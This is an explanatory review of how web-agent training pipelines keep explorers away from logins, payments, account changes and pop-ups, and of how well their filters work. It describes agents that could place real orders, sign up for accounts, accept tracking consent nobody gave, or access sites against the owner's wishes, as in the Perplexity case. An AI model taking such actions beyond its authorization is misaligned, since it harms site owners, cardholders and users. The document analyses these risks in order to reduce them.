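# Excluding logins, payments and account changes from web-agent training and exploration

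## What web agents do, and which actions their training leaves out

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on websites by issuing browser actions such as clicking and typing. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest nonstop flight from Seattle to Tokyo, the agent opens a travel site, fills in the search form, sorts the results and reports back. To learn this, a model needs step-by-step examples of websites in use. The internet has very few recordings of people doing this, and paying people to make them is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use exploration, in which a model or crawler acts on a site without a user's request, to find out what the site allows and to record it.

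A model acting freely on a website can also log out, open an account or buy something, so the people who build these pipelines usually exclude some actions. *AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a typical example, excludes login and logout, account creation or modification, payments, and transient elements such as ads and pop-ups.

Faisal and colleagues file logins and logouts under "authorization", which is what the word usually means in web-agent research. Security engineers would call this authentication, which is proving who you are. They use authorization to mean what an identified user may do, for instance whether an employee may open the payroll file. Some web-agent researchers follow the engineers' usage. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes domains behind a login as "gated by authentication".

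### The agent loop

At each step, a web agent receives a picture or description of the current page and picks one action. The browser carries out the action, and the agent repeats the process with the resulting page. MolmoWeb, an openly released agent, receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, the page's address and title, and the last ten actions (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, *MolmoWeb*, 2026). It outputs a short piece of reasoning followed by an action, such as a click at given screen coordinates.

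Other agents read page code instead of pixels, usually the accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields that browsers prepare for tools such as screen readers. The agent in *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) gets a flattened version of this tree and picks the element to click by its identifier. Text supplies exact labels, but a single page can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowserForge* that the tree also varies between sites and changes whenever a designer restyles the page. Like Gupta and colleagues, they compromise by using the tree while producing training data and then training the final agent on screenshots alone.

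Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. The browser is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here a screenshot and an address. It then chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the task, $o_{\leq t}$ is everything observed so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the next state. The words "partially observable" matter a good deal for exclusion. The screen may show a button marked "Continue", but whether that button opens another form or charges a saved card can depend on data that never appears on the screen.

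MolmoWeb has thirteen actions, including clicking at a coordinate, typing text, scrolling and sending the user a message. None of them is "pay" or "log in". An agent submits a payment with the same click action it uses to open a menu, so a developer can't rule out payments by deleting an action from the list. A person or a program has to judge what a click would do on a given page.

### From exploration to training data

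Gandhi and Neubig distinguish two styles of exploration. In the interaction-first style, a model explores a site with loose directions, and another model then writes a task that the recorded steps would fulfil. In the instruction-first style, a language model looks at a page and proposes tasks for an agent to attempt, and the attempts can become training data. The first style reaches deeper pages but is repetitive. The second produces more useful tasks, though some are impossible on the site.

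BrowserForge is a recent instruction-first pipeline. It takes a page address from a large public web crawl and opens the page in a browser. A language model reads the screenshot and accessibility tree, writes three candidate tasks, checks them against the page and keeps the one that looks most feasible. An agent then attempts that task on the live page, and the system saves the trajectory, the sequence of pages seen and actions taken. The average run has 8.8 steps.

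A simple rule then discards runs that never reached a proper finish, and a model compares the task with the last three screenshots and rejects runs that do not seem to have accomplished it. These filters kept roughly 600,000 of about 1.8 million recorded steps.

The last stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The model learns to predict each recorded action from the task, the current page and the earlier steps. After fine-tuning on data from this pipeline, a small model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, rose from 25.66% to 33.33%. Kar and colleagues follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes new attempts at tasks during training and a judge's verdict serves as the reward. The model therefore keeps acting on websites, or copies of them, long after the first recordings are complete.

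The judges are models too, and they make mistakes. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 trajectories and found that they agreed on 81. The judge passed 53 of the trajectories, but humans rated 14 of those as failures.

Dropping a run from the training data does not undo what the model did on the website, even if the judge is perfect. Gandhi and Neubig's pipeline produced 26,749 trajectories, and they fine-tuned only on the 9,504 successes, but the model also clicked and typed in the other 17,245.

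### Live sites and sandboxes

This was harmless in Gandhi and Neubig's work because their websites were sandboxes, which are private copies or imitations that an operator can reset after use. They used WebArena, a benchmark whose self-hosted clones include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. On a live site, meaning a real public website, an agent's orders go to a real warehouse and real people read its comments.

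Live sites offer more variety than sandboxes. BrowserForge collected one trajectory from each of 203,238 websites, whereas Awadallah and colleagues built six sandboxes for Fara-1.5, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace. Each sandbox has a database that resets between runs, so a model can practise sending messages there without anyone receiving them.

Live sites are also awkward to train on. Kar and colleagues cite timeouts, bot detection and constant change, and they replace the live web with recorded traffic that a server replays offline and imitation sites that a coding model writes from scratch. They built 15,600 cached environments and about 2,800 synthetic sites, which shows that sandboxes can be made in large numbers. They concede, however, that a synthetic site may differ from the real one in ways that matter.

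The word "sandbox" can mislead here because Tang and colleagues use it for browsers that are isolated only from one another. Up to 300 of these browsers run in parallel, and they open live websites, so a site would receive an order from one of them like any other order.

### Three meanings of "excluded"

When the builders of a web agent say they exclude payments, they may mean that the model never pays while exploring an online shop, that the training data contains no payments, or that the finished agent is not allowed to pay on a user's behalf. These are easy to confuse because a single measure often achieves two of them, but each can hold without the others.

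A ban on payments can apply to exploration, to the training data or to the deployed agent, and any one of these bans can be in place without the others. If the explorer always stops at the card form but the builders add recordings of their own staff checking out, the explorer buys nothing, yet the model learns to pay and the product lets it. If the explorer misreads a one-click button and orders a kettle, the builders can delete the run to keep payments out of the training data, but the order has still been placed, and nothing stops the finished agent from trying to buy another kettle for a user. If the builders let the model make purchases in a sandbox copy of the shop, train on all of them, and ship a product that refuses to type into card fields, the ban applies only to the deployed agent.

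The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) states in *MolmoWeb* (2026), its announcement of the agent, that it did not train the model on tasks that require logins or financial transactions. Its public demo separately blocks actions on password and credit card fields. Those blocks are not part of the model, so anyone who downloads MolmoWeb gets an agent with no training in payments and no built-in block against attempting one.

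An agent's behavior is hard to predict at steps its training left out. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) made their data-generating agents halt at every critical point, a moment when the agent should ask the user before going on, such as just before buying a flight. They acknowledge that the training data therefore contains no examples of what happens after those points, and that the model "may not behave as expected" there.

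The successor, Fara-1.5, has a separate rule at each level. The model may not create accounts or post on forums while it explores live sites. The pipeline rejects any trajectory that crosses a critical point without prior approval. The finished agent may complete a purchase or submit a form once the user has agreed.

A single trajectory can also include the steps leading up to an excluded action. Pahuja and colleagues instructed their agents to stop at login prompts, payment requests and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), so that no real transaction would occur. In their worked example, the task is to buy a Wi-Fi router on Amazon. The trajectory ends with a click on "Buy Now", and the judge marked it a success. The data leaves out the payment but includes the task description and the click that starts the checkout.

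### Actions with consequences

State-changing, irreversible and high-stakes actions are easy to confuse but worth distinguishing. A state-changing action alters something the site stores, such as a cart, a post or an order. An irreversible action is a state-changing action whose effects nobody can fully undo. A high-stakes action has serious financial, legal or personal consequences, whether or not anyone can undo it.

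Adding a kettle to a cart changes the site's state, but one more click undoes it. Gupta and colleagues include adding to a cart among the basic skills in MolmoWeb's training data. A public comment can't be fully undone, because people may read it before its author deletes it. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a taxonomy of the effects of actions in mobile apps, makes the same point about sensitive information. An irreversible action can still be low-stakes, such as posting a comment that a soup recipe needs more salt.

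A refundable purchase is the opposite case. Two thousand dollars for a laptop is a serious sum for most people, but a buyer who cancels within the hour gets it back. Reversing the purchase becomes harder with time. In the same taxonomy, cancelling an order is simple before it ships, but afterwards the buyer has to send the goods back, and the confirmation emails remain either way. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) has a label between reversible and irreversible that suits such cases. It calls an action "compensatable" if a later step can make up for it without erasing it.

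People find reversibility hard to judge. When trained annotators applied the taxonomy to recorded app actions, the first two agreed on reversibility 55.5% of the time, against 95.0% for the overall level of impact. Some of that gap may be because annotators had five options for reversibility and three for impact. Still, a rule such as "do nothing irreversible" looks hard to apply.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites, combines these properties into a single scale. SAFE actions have trivial effects and change no state. LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone. HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, which may be financial or legal or may affect other people. The excluded categories don't match this scale well. They include logging out, which WebGuard rates LOW. None of them covers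 posting a public review, which WebGuard rates HIGH, so a filter that enforced the list perfectly would still let that action through.

### Recall and precision

Pipelines often use a model-based filter, a language model that decides whether a site, task or action is allowed. Recall and precision measure how well the filter works. Recall is the share of risky items that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are risky. Suppose the shop offers 100 possible actions, of which 10 are risky, and the filter flags 12, of which 9 are risky. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The explorer may carry out the one risky action that the filter missed, and the agent never gets to practise the three harmless actions that the filter flagged.

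Precision or recall alone can make a filter look better than it is. A filter that flags all 100 actions in the shop, 10 of which are risky, has perfect recall but 10% precision. Accuracy is also a poor guide when risky actions are rare, because a filter that flags nothing is right about 90 of the 100 actions but has zero recall.

Zheng and colleagues note that a filter with 95% recall still misses one in 20 risky actions, which they consider intolerable for financial transactions and legal commitments. The number of misses also grows with the amount of exploration. If only one in a thousand of BrowserForge's 1.8 million steps were risky, that filter would miss about 90 of them.

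## Why logins, payments and account changes are excluded, and pop-ups too

The harm from failing to exclude an action depends on what the action does. An explorer that clicks on a pop-up by mistake wastes a step, but one that orders a kettle spends money and makes someone fulfil the order.

Builders may bar an action because it could harm other people, because they lack the authority to take it (it may need someone else's password, for instance), because it could spoil the rest of the exploration run, or because the recording may make poor training data. A sandbox removes only some of these reasons. Ordering from a copy of a shop doesn't lead to a real purchase, but logging out of the copy still ends the session.

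### The reasons builders give

Builders seldom explain their exclusion lists. Faisal and colleagues write that AutoSurfer removes "redundant, risky and unimportant" tasks, but they don't explain which of those words applies to logins and which to pop-ups. Harm to outsiders can't have been a pressing concern in their experiments, because they ran on WebArena's copies of websites. They let the explorer create a forum on the copy of Reddit, and in one of their examples it edits a post and comments on it. Other people would see all of that on the real Reddit, so a list designed mainly to prevent harm would probably have covered posting.

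*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a pipeline in which a language model proposed tasks for 150,000 live websites and agents attempted them. The researchers told the model to write only tasks that do "not modify the state of the web", and they list purchases, comments and new accounts as things to avoid. One acceptable task they give is finding the price of an LG monitor on Amazon. They also had the model skip sites that require a login. They say they worry about personal data, the burden on websites, and "noisy" model-written text polluting the internet.

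Pahuja and colleagues stop their agents at login prompts and card forms to prevent real transactions. A reader has to infer most of the other reasons from how websites and exploration programs behave.

### Logging in

An explorer needs someone's credentials to log in. A real customer's password would give the explorer access to that customer's address, messages and order history, and the explorer records the pages it visits. Trabucco and colleagues say they skipped social media and forums to avoid this kind of exposure, since those sites are likely to contain personal information. They also release only their prompts and the agents' actions, not the source code of the pages, but concede that some private material may still get through.

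A model fine-tuned on a run in which the agent typed a password could learn to produce that password. Builders could replace the password with a placeholder before training, but they would have to find every copy, including any in the model's written reasoning.

Test accounts solve the privacy problem because they hold no real person's data, but they don't get the agent past login checks. Many sites send a code to a phone or show a CAPTCHA when someone logs in from an unfamiliar browser, and the run ends there.

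An operator can sign in beforehand and hand the open session to the explorer. Faisal and colleagues seem to have done this, because their explorer opens a menu under its own profile name on the Reddit copy, and they explicitly allow it to view accounts and profiles. An explorer that starts logged in doesn't need a login task, so they may have excluded logins more because they were redundant than because they were risky.

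### Logging out

Logging out harms nobody, so WebGuard rates it LOW, but it does damage the exploration run. AutoSurfer explores breadth-first, starting with the home page, then the pages one step away, then the pages beyond those. It keeps a queue of the pages it has found and the actions that lead to each one.

The logout link is usually in the profile menu, which is usually on the home page, so an explorer that tries everything will log itself out early. Its queue may then hold dozens of pages that it can no longer reach, because the recorded clicks now lead to a login form. If the builders have also barred it from logging in, it cannot get back to those pages.

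The recordings get worse too. The explorer continues, but it now gets the pages a logged-out visitor would get. A task such as "change my notification settings" ends at a login page through no fault of the agent, and a judge may conclude that the site doesn't offer the feature.

Faisal and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but people who run web security scanners have long dealt with the same problem. A scanner is a program that crawls a website and tests its pages for weaknesses. Many of those pages are behind a login, so the tester gives the scanner a logged-in session. A crawler that follows every link will eventually follow "Log out". After that it tests only the public pages, and the results may look reassuring because it never reached the rest.

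The documentation for Skipfish, a scanner Google released in 2010, describes two remedies. The tester can list addresses the scanner must not fetch, such as the logout page, or make the scanner refuse any attempt by the site to set or delete cookies, the small pieces of data a browser sends to show that it is logged in. Refusing cookie changes works even if nobody has identified the logout link, but it fails when the site also ends the session on its server.

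A list of addresses is reliable for one known site, but someone has to write it, which is impractical for 150,000 sites. A language model is useful at that scale because it can recognise logout buttons it has never seen before, even one labelled "Kirjaudu ulos" on a Finnish site. But unlike a fixed list, it may get the same button wrong on the next page.

### Creating and changing accounts

An account that an explorer creates has no real user, but the site may count it in its membership figures, send it a welcome email and store its details for years. One such account does little harm, but an explorer that signed up wherever it could on as many sites as BrowserForge visited might leave tens of thousands of them. Trabucco and colleagues include creating accounts among the changes that agents should not make to the internet.

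Signing up also raises a problem of authority that builders tend not to mention, because it usually means accepting the site's terms of service. An AI model can't be a party to a contract, so the agreement presumably binds the developer, who may never have read it. If the terms forbid automated use, the explorer may breach them by continuing to use the site.

Sign-up forms are also awkward to train on. They ask for a name, a date of birth and an email address, which an explorer has to invent if it isn't acting for a real person. The run then tends to stall because the explorer can't open the inbox with the confirmation link. A model trained on many such runs would get a lot of practice at making up personal details.

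Changing an existing account poses little risk to other people if the account belongs to the developer, but the explorer can lock itself out by changing the password or deleting the account. It can also alter everything it sees afterwards. If it switches the language to German while trying out the settings page, every later page is in German, and the recordings no longer show what an English-speaking user would see. These problems also arise in a sandbox, at least until someone resets it, which may be why Faisal and colleagues exclude account changes there. They keep the task of opening the settings page, so the explorer may look at the settings without saving new ones.

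### Payments

Payments have the most obvious potential for harm. A purchase takes money from whoever owns the card and creates work for other people. Workers pack and deliver an item, a restaurant starts cooking an order, and a hotel may turn away a real guest because of a booking. Cancelling can bring back the money, but not the time people have already spent.

A payment also requires the cardholder's consent, and during exploration nobody has asked for the purchase. A developer could supply a company card with a low limit, which would authorize the purchases and cap spending, but people would still have to fill the orders.

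Without a card, the explorer has to stop at the payment form. If it invents a card number, the form rejects it, and the recording is a poor example of how to pay because it shows an agent entering false payment details and getting an error.

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) says that submitting sensitive forms or starting transactions may be impossible to undo, and gives this as one reason to train agents in simulation. Its simulator is a language model that predicts the page that would follow each action, so an agent can press "Place order" and receive an invented confirmation page.

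To train the simulator, however, they first needed recordings of real websites. They collected 293,000 trajectories using crawlers that chose actions at random, including clicking buttons and filling in forms, for three to ten steps per site. A crawler with no saved card is unlikely to buy anything, but it could easily send a business a meaningless enquiry. Simulation therefore protects websites while the agent trains, but not during the crawl needed to build the simulator.

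### Pop-ups and other transient elements

Unlike the other items on the list, most pop-ups are harmless. The most likely reason to exclude them is that they don't appear consistently. A newsletter pop-up may appear on the first visit and never again, or only after thirty seconds. If an explorer records "close the newsletter offer" as the first step to reaching a page, that step will fail whenever the offer doesn't appear.

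Pop-ups can also cause an explorer to record the wrong result for an action. After each action, AutoSurfer checks whether it is still on the same page and the page's appearance has changed moderately, which it treats as a sign that a menu has opened. If an advertisement appears at that moment, AutoSurfer could attribute it to the click and record its buttons as menu options. Faisal and colleagues call these elements "transient" but do not describe this failure, which is inferred from their method.

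Some transient elements do have consequences. Many advertisers pay for each click, so an explorer that clicks on advertisements spends their money. A cookie banner records whether a visitor consents to tracking, and a permission request controls access to the visitor's location or camera. When an explorer clicks "Accept all", the site records a consent that no person gave. This matters little while the explorer has no personal data to protect, but if the click enters the training data, the finished agent may accept tracking for a user who would have refused.

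Faisal and colleagues also exclude modals, which are windows that block the rest of the page until the visitor responds. Some are advertisements, but others, such as a "Delete this file?" confirmation, appear every time a visitor takes a particular action, so unreliability is no reason to exclude them. An agent also has to handle pop-ups once it is in use, and it may do so badly if it has never practised.

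### What explorers owe to websites

Trabucco and colleagues propose three guidelines for building agents at this scale. Agents should not change the state of the internet by making accounts, creating posts or submitting content. Developers should limit how fast and how many times agents interact with a website. They should also remove copyrighted, private and sensitive material from the training data. The first two guidelines apply to exploration, and none of the three covers what a finished agent may do for a user.

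The ban on changes is broader than AutoSurfer's list because it covers posts and comments. The limits on traffic address a problem that no list of forbidden actions can fix. Shops use analytics software to see what visitors look at, and Trabucco and colleagues worry that visits by agents will distort the figures, which can affect prices and decisions about products. If agents keep opening the page for one kettle, even without buying it or adding it to a cart, the shop may conclude that demand is rising and charge more.

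InSTA therefore assigned one task to each website and allowed at most ten actions. Visits averaged 30 seconds, or about 1,250 hours of browsing across 150,000 sites, but no single site received much of it. Training on the saved recordings adds no traffic, unlike reinforcement learning on live sites.

These limits rule out thorough exploration. AutoSurfer explores a site until it has covered every page it found or built 1,000 multi-step tasks, which would take far more than ten actions. That is fine on a sandbox copy, but a developer who wanted the same coverage of a live shop would have to break the guideline or get the owner's permission.

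Trabucco and colleagues also suggest a standard called agents.txt, through which owners could give that permission. It would be equivalent to robots.txt, a file many websites already publish to list the pages crawlers should leave alone. Owners could use agents.txt to limit the rate and number of interactions, keep agents off certain pages and hide parts of a page from them. They could also point agents to "playgrounds", practice areas that imitate the site's main functions with simulated data. An agent could then rehearse a checkout without placing a real order, and its visits would stay out of the shop's real traffic.

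A text file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, so agents.txt would only work if developers chose to follow it. Playgrounds would cost money to build and maintain, and site owners would be paying to train someone else's agent. Some owners might accept that in return for cleaner analytics, but others would rather keep outside agents away, as Amazon has tried to do.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

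The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop "covertly" sending agents into the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

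The federal claim rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which covers access to a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization. Customers had let the assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had withdrawn its permission, and the court thought this refusal mattered despite the customers' consent.

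The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on August 4, 2026. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The law applies to whoever accesses the computer, and the judges took that to mean a person. Comet runs on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, while the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

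The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and the judges sent the case back to the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court answered it "on the facts presented". Rijo adds that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "unintended consequences" of agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

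*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so a dispute about the facts could matter a good deal. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice citing Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

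The lawsuit is about what an agent may do for a user, so it applies only indirectly to exploration and training. An explorer has no user; the developer directs it, and the browser often runs on the developer's machines. By the appeals court's reasoning, the developer would seem to be the one accessing the website, so the ruling offers little protection to a company that sends explorers into accounts. The ruling also doesn't make exploring public pages unlawful, because Amazon's case concerns password-protected accounts.

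Amazon's contract claims may prove more relevant. A developer who opens an account for an explorer accepts the site's terms, and could breach them even if the explorer never buys anything. A customer who asks an agent to reorder coffee has not obviously agreed to let the agent's developer train on their order history, and the August ruling does not settle that question.

In the table, "stated" means at least one team of builders gives the concern in writing, and "inferred" means the concern follows from how websites or exploration programs work.

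| Category | Harm to others | Lack of authority | Damage to the run | Poor training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Stated: exposes personal data | Inferred: needs someone's credentials | Inferred: phone codes and CAPTCHAs stop it | Inferred: may record passwords |
| Logout | Little or none | Little or none | Inferred: ends the session | Inferred: later tasks fail at a login page |
| Account creation | Stated: changes the site by adding accounts | Inferred: accepts terms of service | Inferred: stalls at email confirmation | Inferred: teaches invented personal details |
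| Account modification | Inferred: slight on a test account | Inferred: needs the account holder's consent | Inferred: can lock the explorer out | Inferred: new settings alter later pages |
| Payments | Stated: causes real transactions | Inferred: needs the cardholder's consent | Inferred: stops at the card form | Inferred: teaches false card details and errors |
| Ads, pop-ups and modals | Inferred: clicks on ads cost advertisers money | Inferred: records consent that nobody gave | Inferred: can look like the result of a click | Inferred: steps don't recur reliably |

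## Filtering websites and tasks before exploration begins

Builders can keep an explorer away from logins and payments by choosing which websites it visits and which tasks it attempts before it opens a browser. Later filters cannot prevent the visit. Choosing early is also fast, because a model reads a website's name much faster than a browser loads its pages. However, the model often has to decide without seeing those pages.

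### How InSTA chooses sites and tasks

Trabucco and colleagues ran the InSTA pipeline, which selects the site and the task in one step, on 150,000 live websites. They started with the Common Crawl Foundation's 2024 map of the web, which lists more than 300 million hosts. They ranked the hosts by PageRank, a score based on the links that lead to a site, and took the top million.

A language model then receives only one domain name, such as burgerking.ca, and no content from the site. It outputs a task of at most 20 words, or "N/A" to drop the site. Its prompt has the rules already mentioned against sites that need a login and tasks that change anything on the web. It also has rules against domains with adult or harmful content and domains that aren't meant for visitors, such as servers that deliver images to other sites. The model should drop any domain it isn't sure is safe.

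The prompt also contains 16 examples, drawn at random from 100 that the researchers picked by hand. The example for GitHub, a code-sharing site, is to find the most starred repository on deep learning. GitHub requires an account to post but not to read, so the model has to judge whether a site is useful to someone who isn't logged in.

Every example task printed in the paper involves looking something up. Some tasks are off by one line from their websites, so ted.com is paired with a task about ocean temperatures, and noaa.gov, the site of the US ocean and weather agency, is paired with one about consumer data. These mismatches might teach the model to propose an impossible task occasionally, but they wouldn't teach it to propose a purchase.

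The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for the full run. It processed the million domains in 14 hours and filtered out about 85% of them, leaving 146,746 tasks for agents to attempt.

The model's "N/A" output includes no reason, so it doesn't distinguish a site that needs an account from a pornography site or an image server. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show how many sites the login rule removed. The model's outputs are also slightly random, and the examples change from one domain to the next, so a borderline site might pass the filter in one run and fail in another.

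### Testing the filter

Trabucco and colleagues tested the filter on 100 domains they had checked by hand, 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable. They counted an answer of "N/A" as flagging the site as unsuitable. They gave the same instructions to one human participant, who had to judge each site from its address without opening it.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Suitable sites rejected, of 50 | Unsuitable sites accepted, of 50 |
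|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 |
| One person | 75% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 17 | 8 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Llama flagged all 50 unsuitable sites with a precision of 0.77, so it must have flagged about 65 sites in total, about 15 of which were suitable.

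All three models date from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. They may recognise more domains, but a model given only a domain name still can't determine what an unfamiliar site looks like.

The paper's abstract gives the filter's accuracy as 97%, but that is the score for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The full run used Llama, which scored 85%. Trabucco and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that recall matters most in a safety filter and that Llama was much cheaper to run. Losing 30% of the suitable sites isn't a serious problem when another 299 million hosts are available.

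The paper also concludes that language models are better than human annotators at screening websites. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person guessing from addresses, and we can infer little from it about how well people would screen websites they could open.

Llama's perfect recall is less reassuring than it sounds, because 50 sites is a small sample. If the filter misses a share $p$ of unsuitable sites, its chance of catching all 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

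$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.058.$$

A filter that misses nearly 6% of unsuitable sites would still get a perfect score on a test of 50 such sites one time in 20, so a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate that high at 95% confidence. Even this assumes that the 50 sites are representative of unsuitable sites in general.

A miss rate of 6% could matter a great deal here, because most of the million sites seem to have been unsuitable. Suppose that Llama did as well on the full million as in the test, rejecting every unsuitable site and 30% of the suitable ones. If $u$ is the share of unsuitable sites, then

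$$u + 0.30(1-u) = 0.85,$$

which makes $u$ about 79%. Llama would have thrown away about 64,000 suitable sites and kept 150,000. If it actually missed 6% of the unsuitable sites, the first term becomes $0.94u$ and $u$ rises to about 86%. About 52,000 unsuitable sites would then be among the 150,000 that it kept, or roughly a third. This is close to the worst case that the test allows, and many of those sites might be harmless image servers.

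### What the test did not measure

Trabucco and colleagues left the 50 unsuitable domains out of the paper because, they say, the content includes harmful and mature material. A pornography site's name often reveals what it is, but few names reveal whether a site requires an account. If most of the 50 were recognizable by name, the test provides little evidence of how well the filter finds sites that require a login. The paper doesn't report recall separately for each reason a domain was unsuitable.

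The paper lists the suitable domains, including burgerking.ca, the jigsaw seller wentworthpuzzles.com and the holiday rental site clickstay.com. These are reasonable choices, since a visitor can, for example, read a menu without ordering. But they also show that a site can pass this filter and still have buttons for ordering and booking.

More importantly, the test covered only domains. It didn't measure whether the proposed tasks obeyed the rule against changing the web, or whether the agents changed anything while attempting them. A separate experiment tested only whether a person could complete the proposed tasks, and 75% of Llama's passed. The largest categories in the full run include news search, recipe search and product lookup, so the model seems to have followed the rule most of the time. But there are almost 8,700 categories, and the researchers don't report checking whether the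 tasks complied.

A harmless task can also lead to a consequential action. For example, an agent might be asked to find out what a shop charges to deliver a kettle. Many shops show this only after the visitor has put the kettle in the cart and entered an address, so a sensible approach to the task takes the agent into the checkout.

InSTA's rule against changing the web appears only in the prompt for the model that writes the tasks. The agent has a separate prompt, which explains how to click, fill in fields and open web addresses. As printed, the agent's prompt contains no rule against buying, posting or signing up. It also lets the agent open any address, including one on a site that the filter rejected.

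InSTA's limit of ten actions per site makes a long checkout difficult to finish, but signing up for a newsletter can take only two. An agent looking up the price of a monitor has little reason to do either, so accidental purchases and signups may have been rare. The filter test can't show whether they were, because nobody counted them.

### Tasks that stop at the cart

Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) at LG AI Research wrote more detailed rules for their task writer. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, they started with 1,000 popular websites that they considered safe and had GPT-4 write tasks for them. They told GPT-4 that the agent has no payment methods and that tasks must not cost money. A shopping task should end when the item is in the cart, and a booking task when the agent has identified the booking. Tasks also must not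 require logging in to a real account or filling in a form that asks for a customer's name or address.

Read strictly, InSTA's rule against changing the web would forbid adding anything to a cart. Logeswaran and colleagues allow up to half of the tasks to involve a cart, which lets their agents practise choosing sizes and dates and gives them a definite place to stop. However, the agent often stops very close to the checkout, where one more click could take it past the limit.

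The smaller list of sites should also help. GPT-4's training data probably includes a good deal about the 1,000 most popular websites, so it can make a fair guess at where browsing ends and buying begins. It has much less information about a local shop ranked 900,000th.

### WebWorld's three kinds of collection

Xiao and colleagues needed recordings to train WebWorld, their website simulator, so they had a reason to seek out the actions that InSTA avoids.

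The candidate websites came from about 680,000 addresses in text collections used to train language models, plus lists of busy websites, including shops and social media. Programs removed sites that didn't load or that contained banned words related to topics such as pornography and gambling. A language model then scored the remaining sites for accessibility, suitable content, interactivity and technical quality.

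None of these scores concerns logins or payments. The interactivity score favours pages with things to click and fill in, which suits a simulator that has to learn what buttons do, but it also favours sites where a click is more likely to have consequences.

The largest collection of browsing data is the 293,000 trajectories from the random crawlers described earlier. The crawlers choose from the controls listed in a page's accessibility tree, without using a language model to predict what a click might do. Xiao and colleagues say their crawler respects robots.txt, but that file doesn't cover which buttons a crawler may press. They also say they neither used made-up identities to fill in forms nor automatically removed personal information from the recordings.

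Another 38,356 trajectories came from language-model agents that set their own goals and explored sites for up to 30 steps. The researchers wrote these agents four prompts, whose restrictions vary considerably.

| Prompt | What the agent should do | What the prompt forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | See as much of the site as possible | Submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering, logging in and other sensitive actions |
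| Self-proposed task | Invent a realistic goal and pursue it | High-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, such as payments |
| Composite interaction | Carry out tasks that combine typing, selecting and clicking | Payments, real personal information and high-risk privacy actions |
| Long-term dependency | Make later pages depend on earlier actions | Nothing stated |

Only the curiosity prompt covers most of the excluded categories. The self-proposed and composite prompts leave the agent to decide whether posting a comment counts as high-risk.

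The long-term dependency prompt pushes the agent in the opposite direction. In it, filling in a three-step form is worth far more than clicking on three news headlines, and the recommended sequence is to choose a size, choose a colour and add the item to the cart. Such sequences help teach a simulator to remember what happened earlier, but the printed prompt contains no instruction to stop before the payment page.

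Only one in four of WebWorld's explorer prompts forbade submitting forms. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many trajectories each prompt produced or how often the agents obeyed.

These prohibitions have an advantage over InSTA's because the agent applies them with the page in front of it and can see, for example, that a form has a field for a card number. However, the same model both pursues the goal and decides whether the next click breaks a rule, and the paper describes no separate check on that decision.

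The remaining 94,001 trajectories came from tasks that a language model wrote in advance. The model analysed a website and suggested tasks a user might want done, such as booking a flight, then varied their details and wording. Agents attempted these tasks, and the researchers kept only the successful runs. They describe no restriction on logins or payments at this stage.

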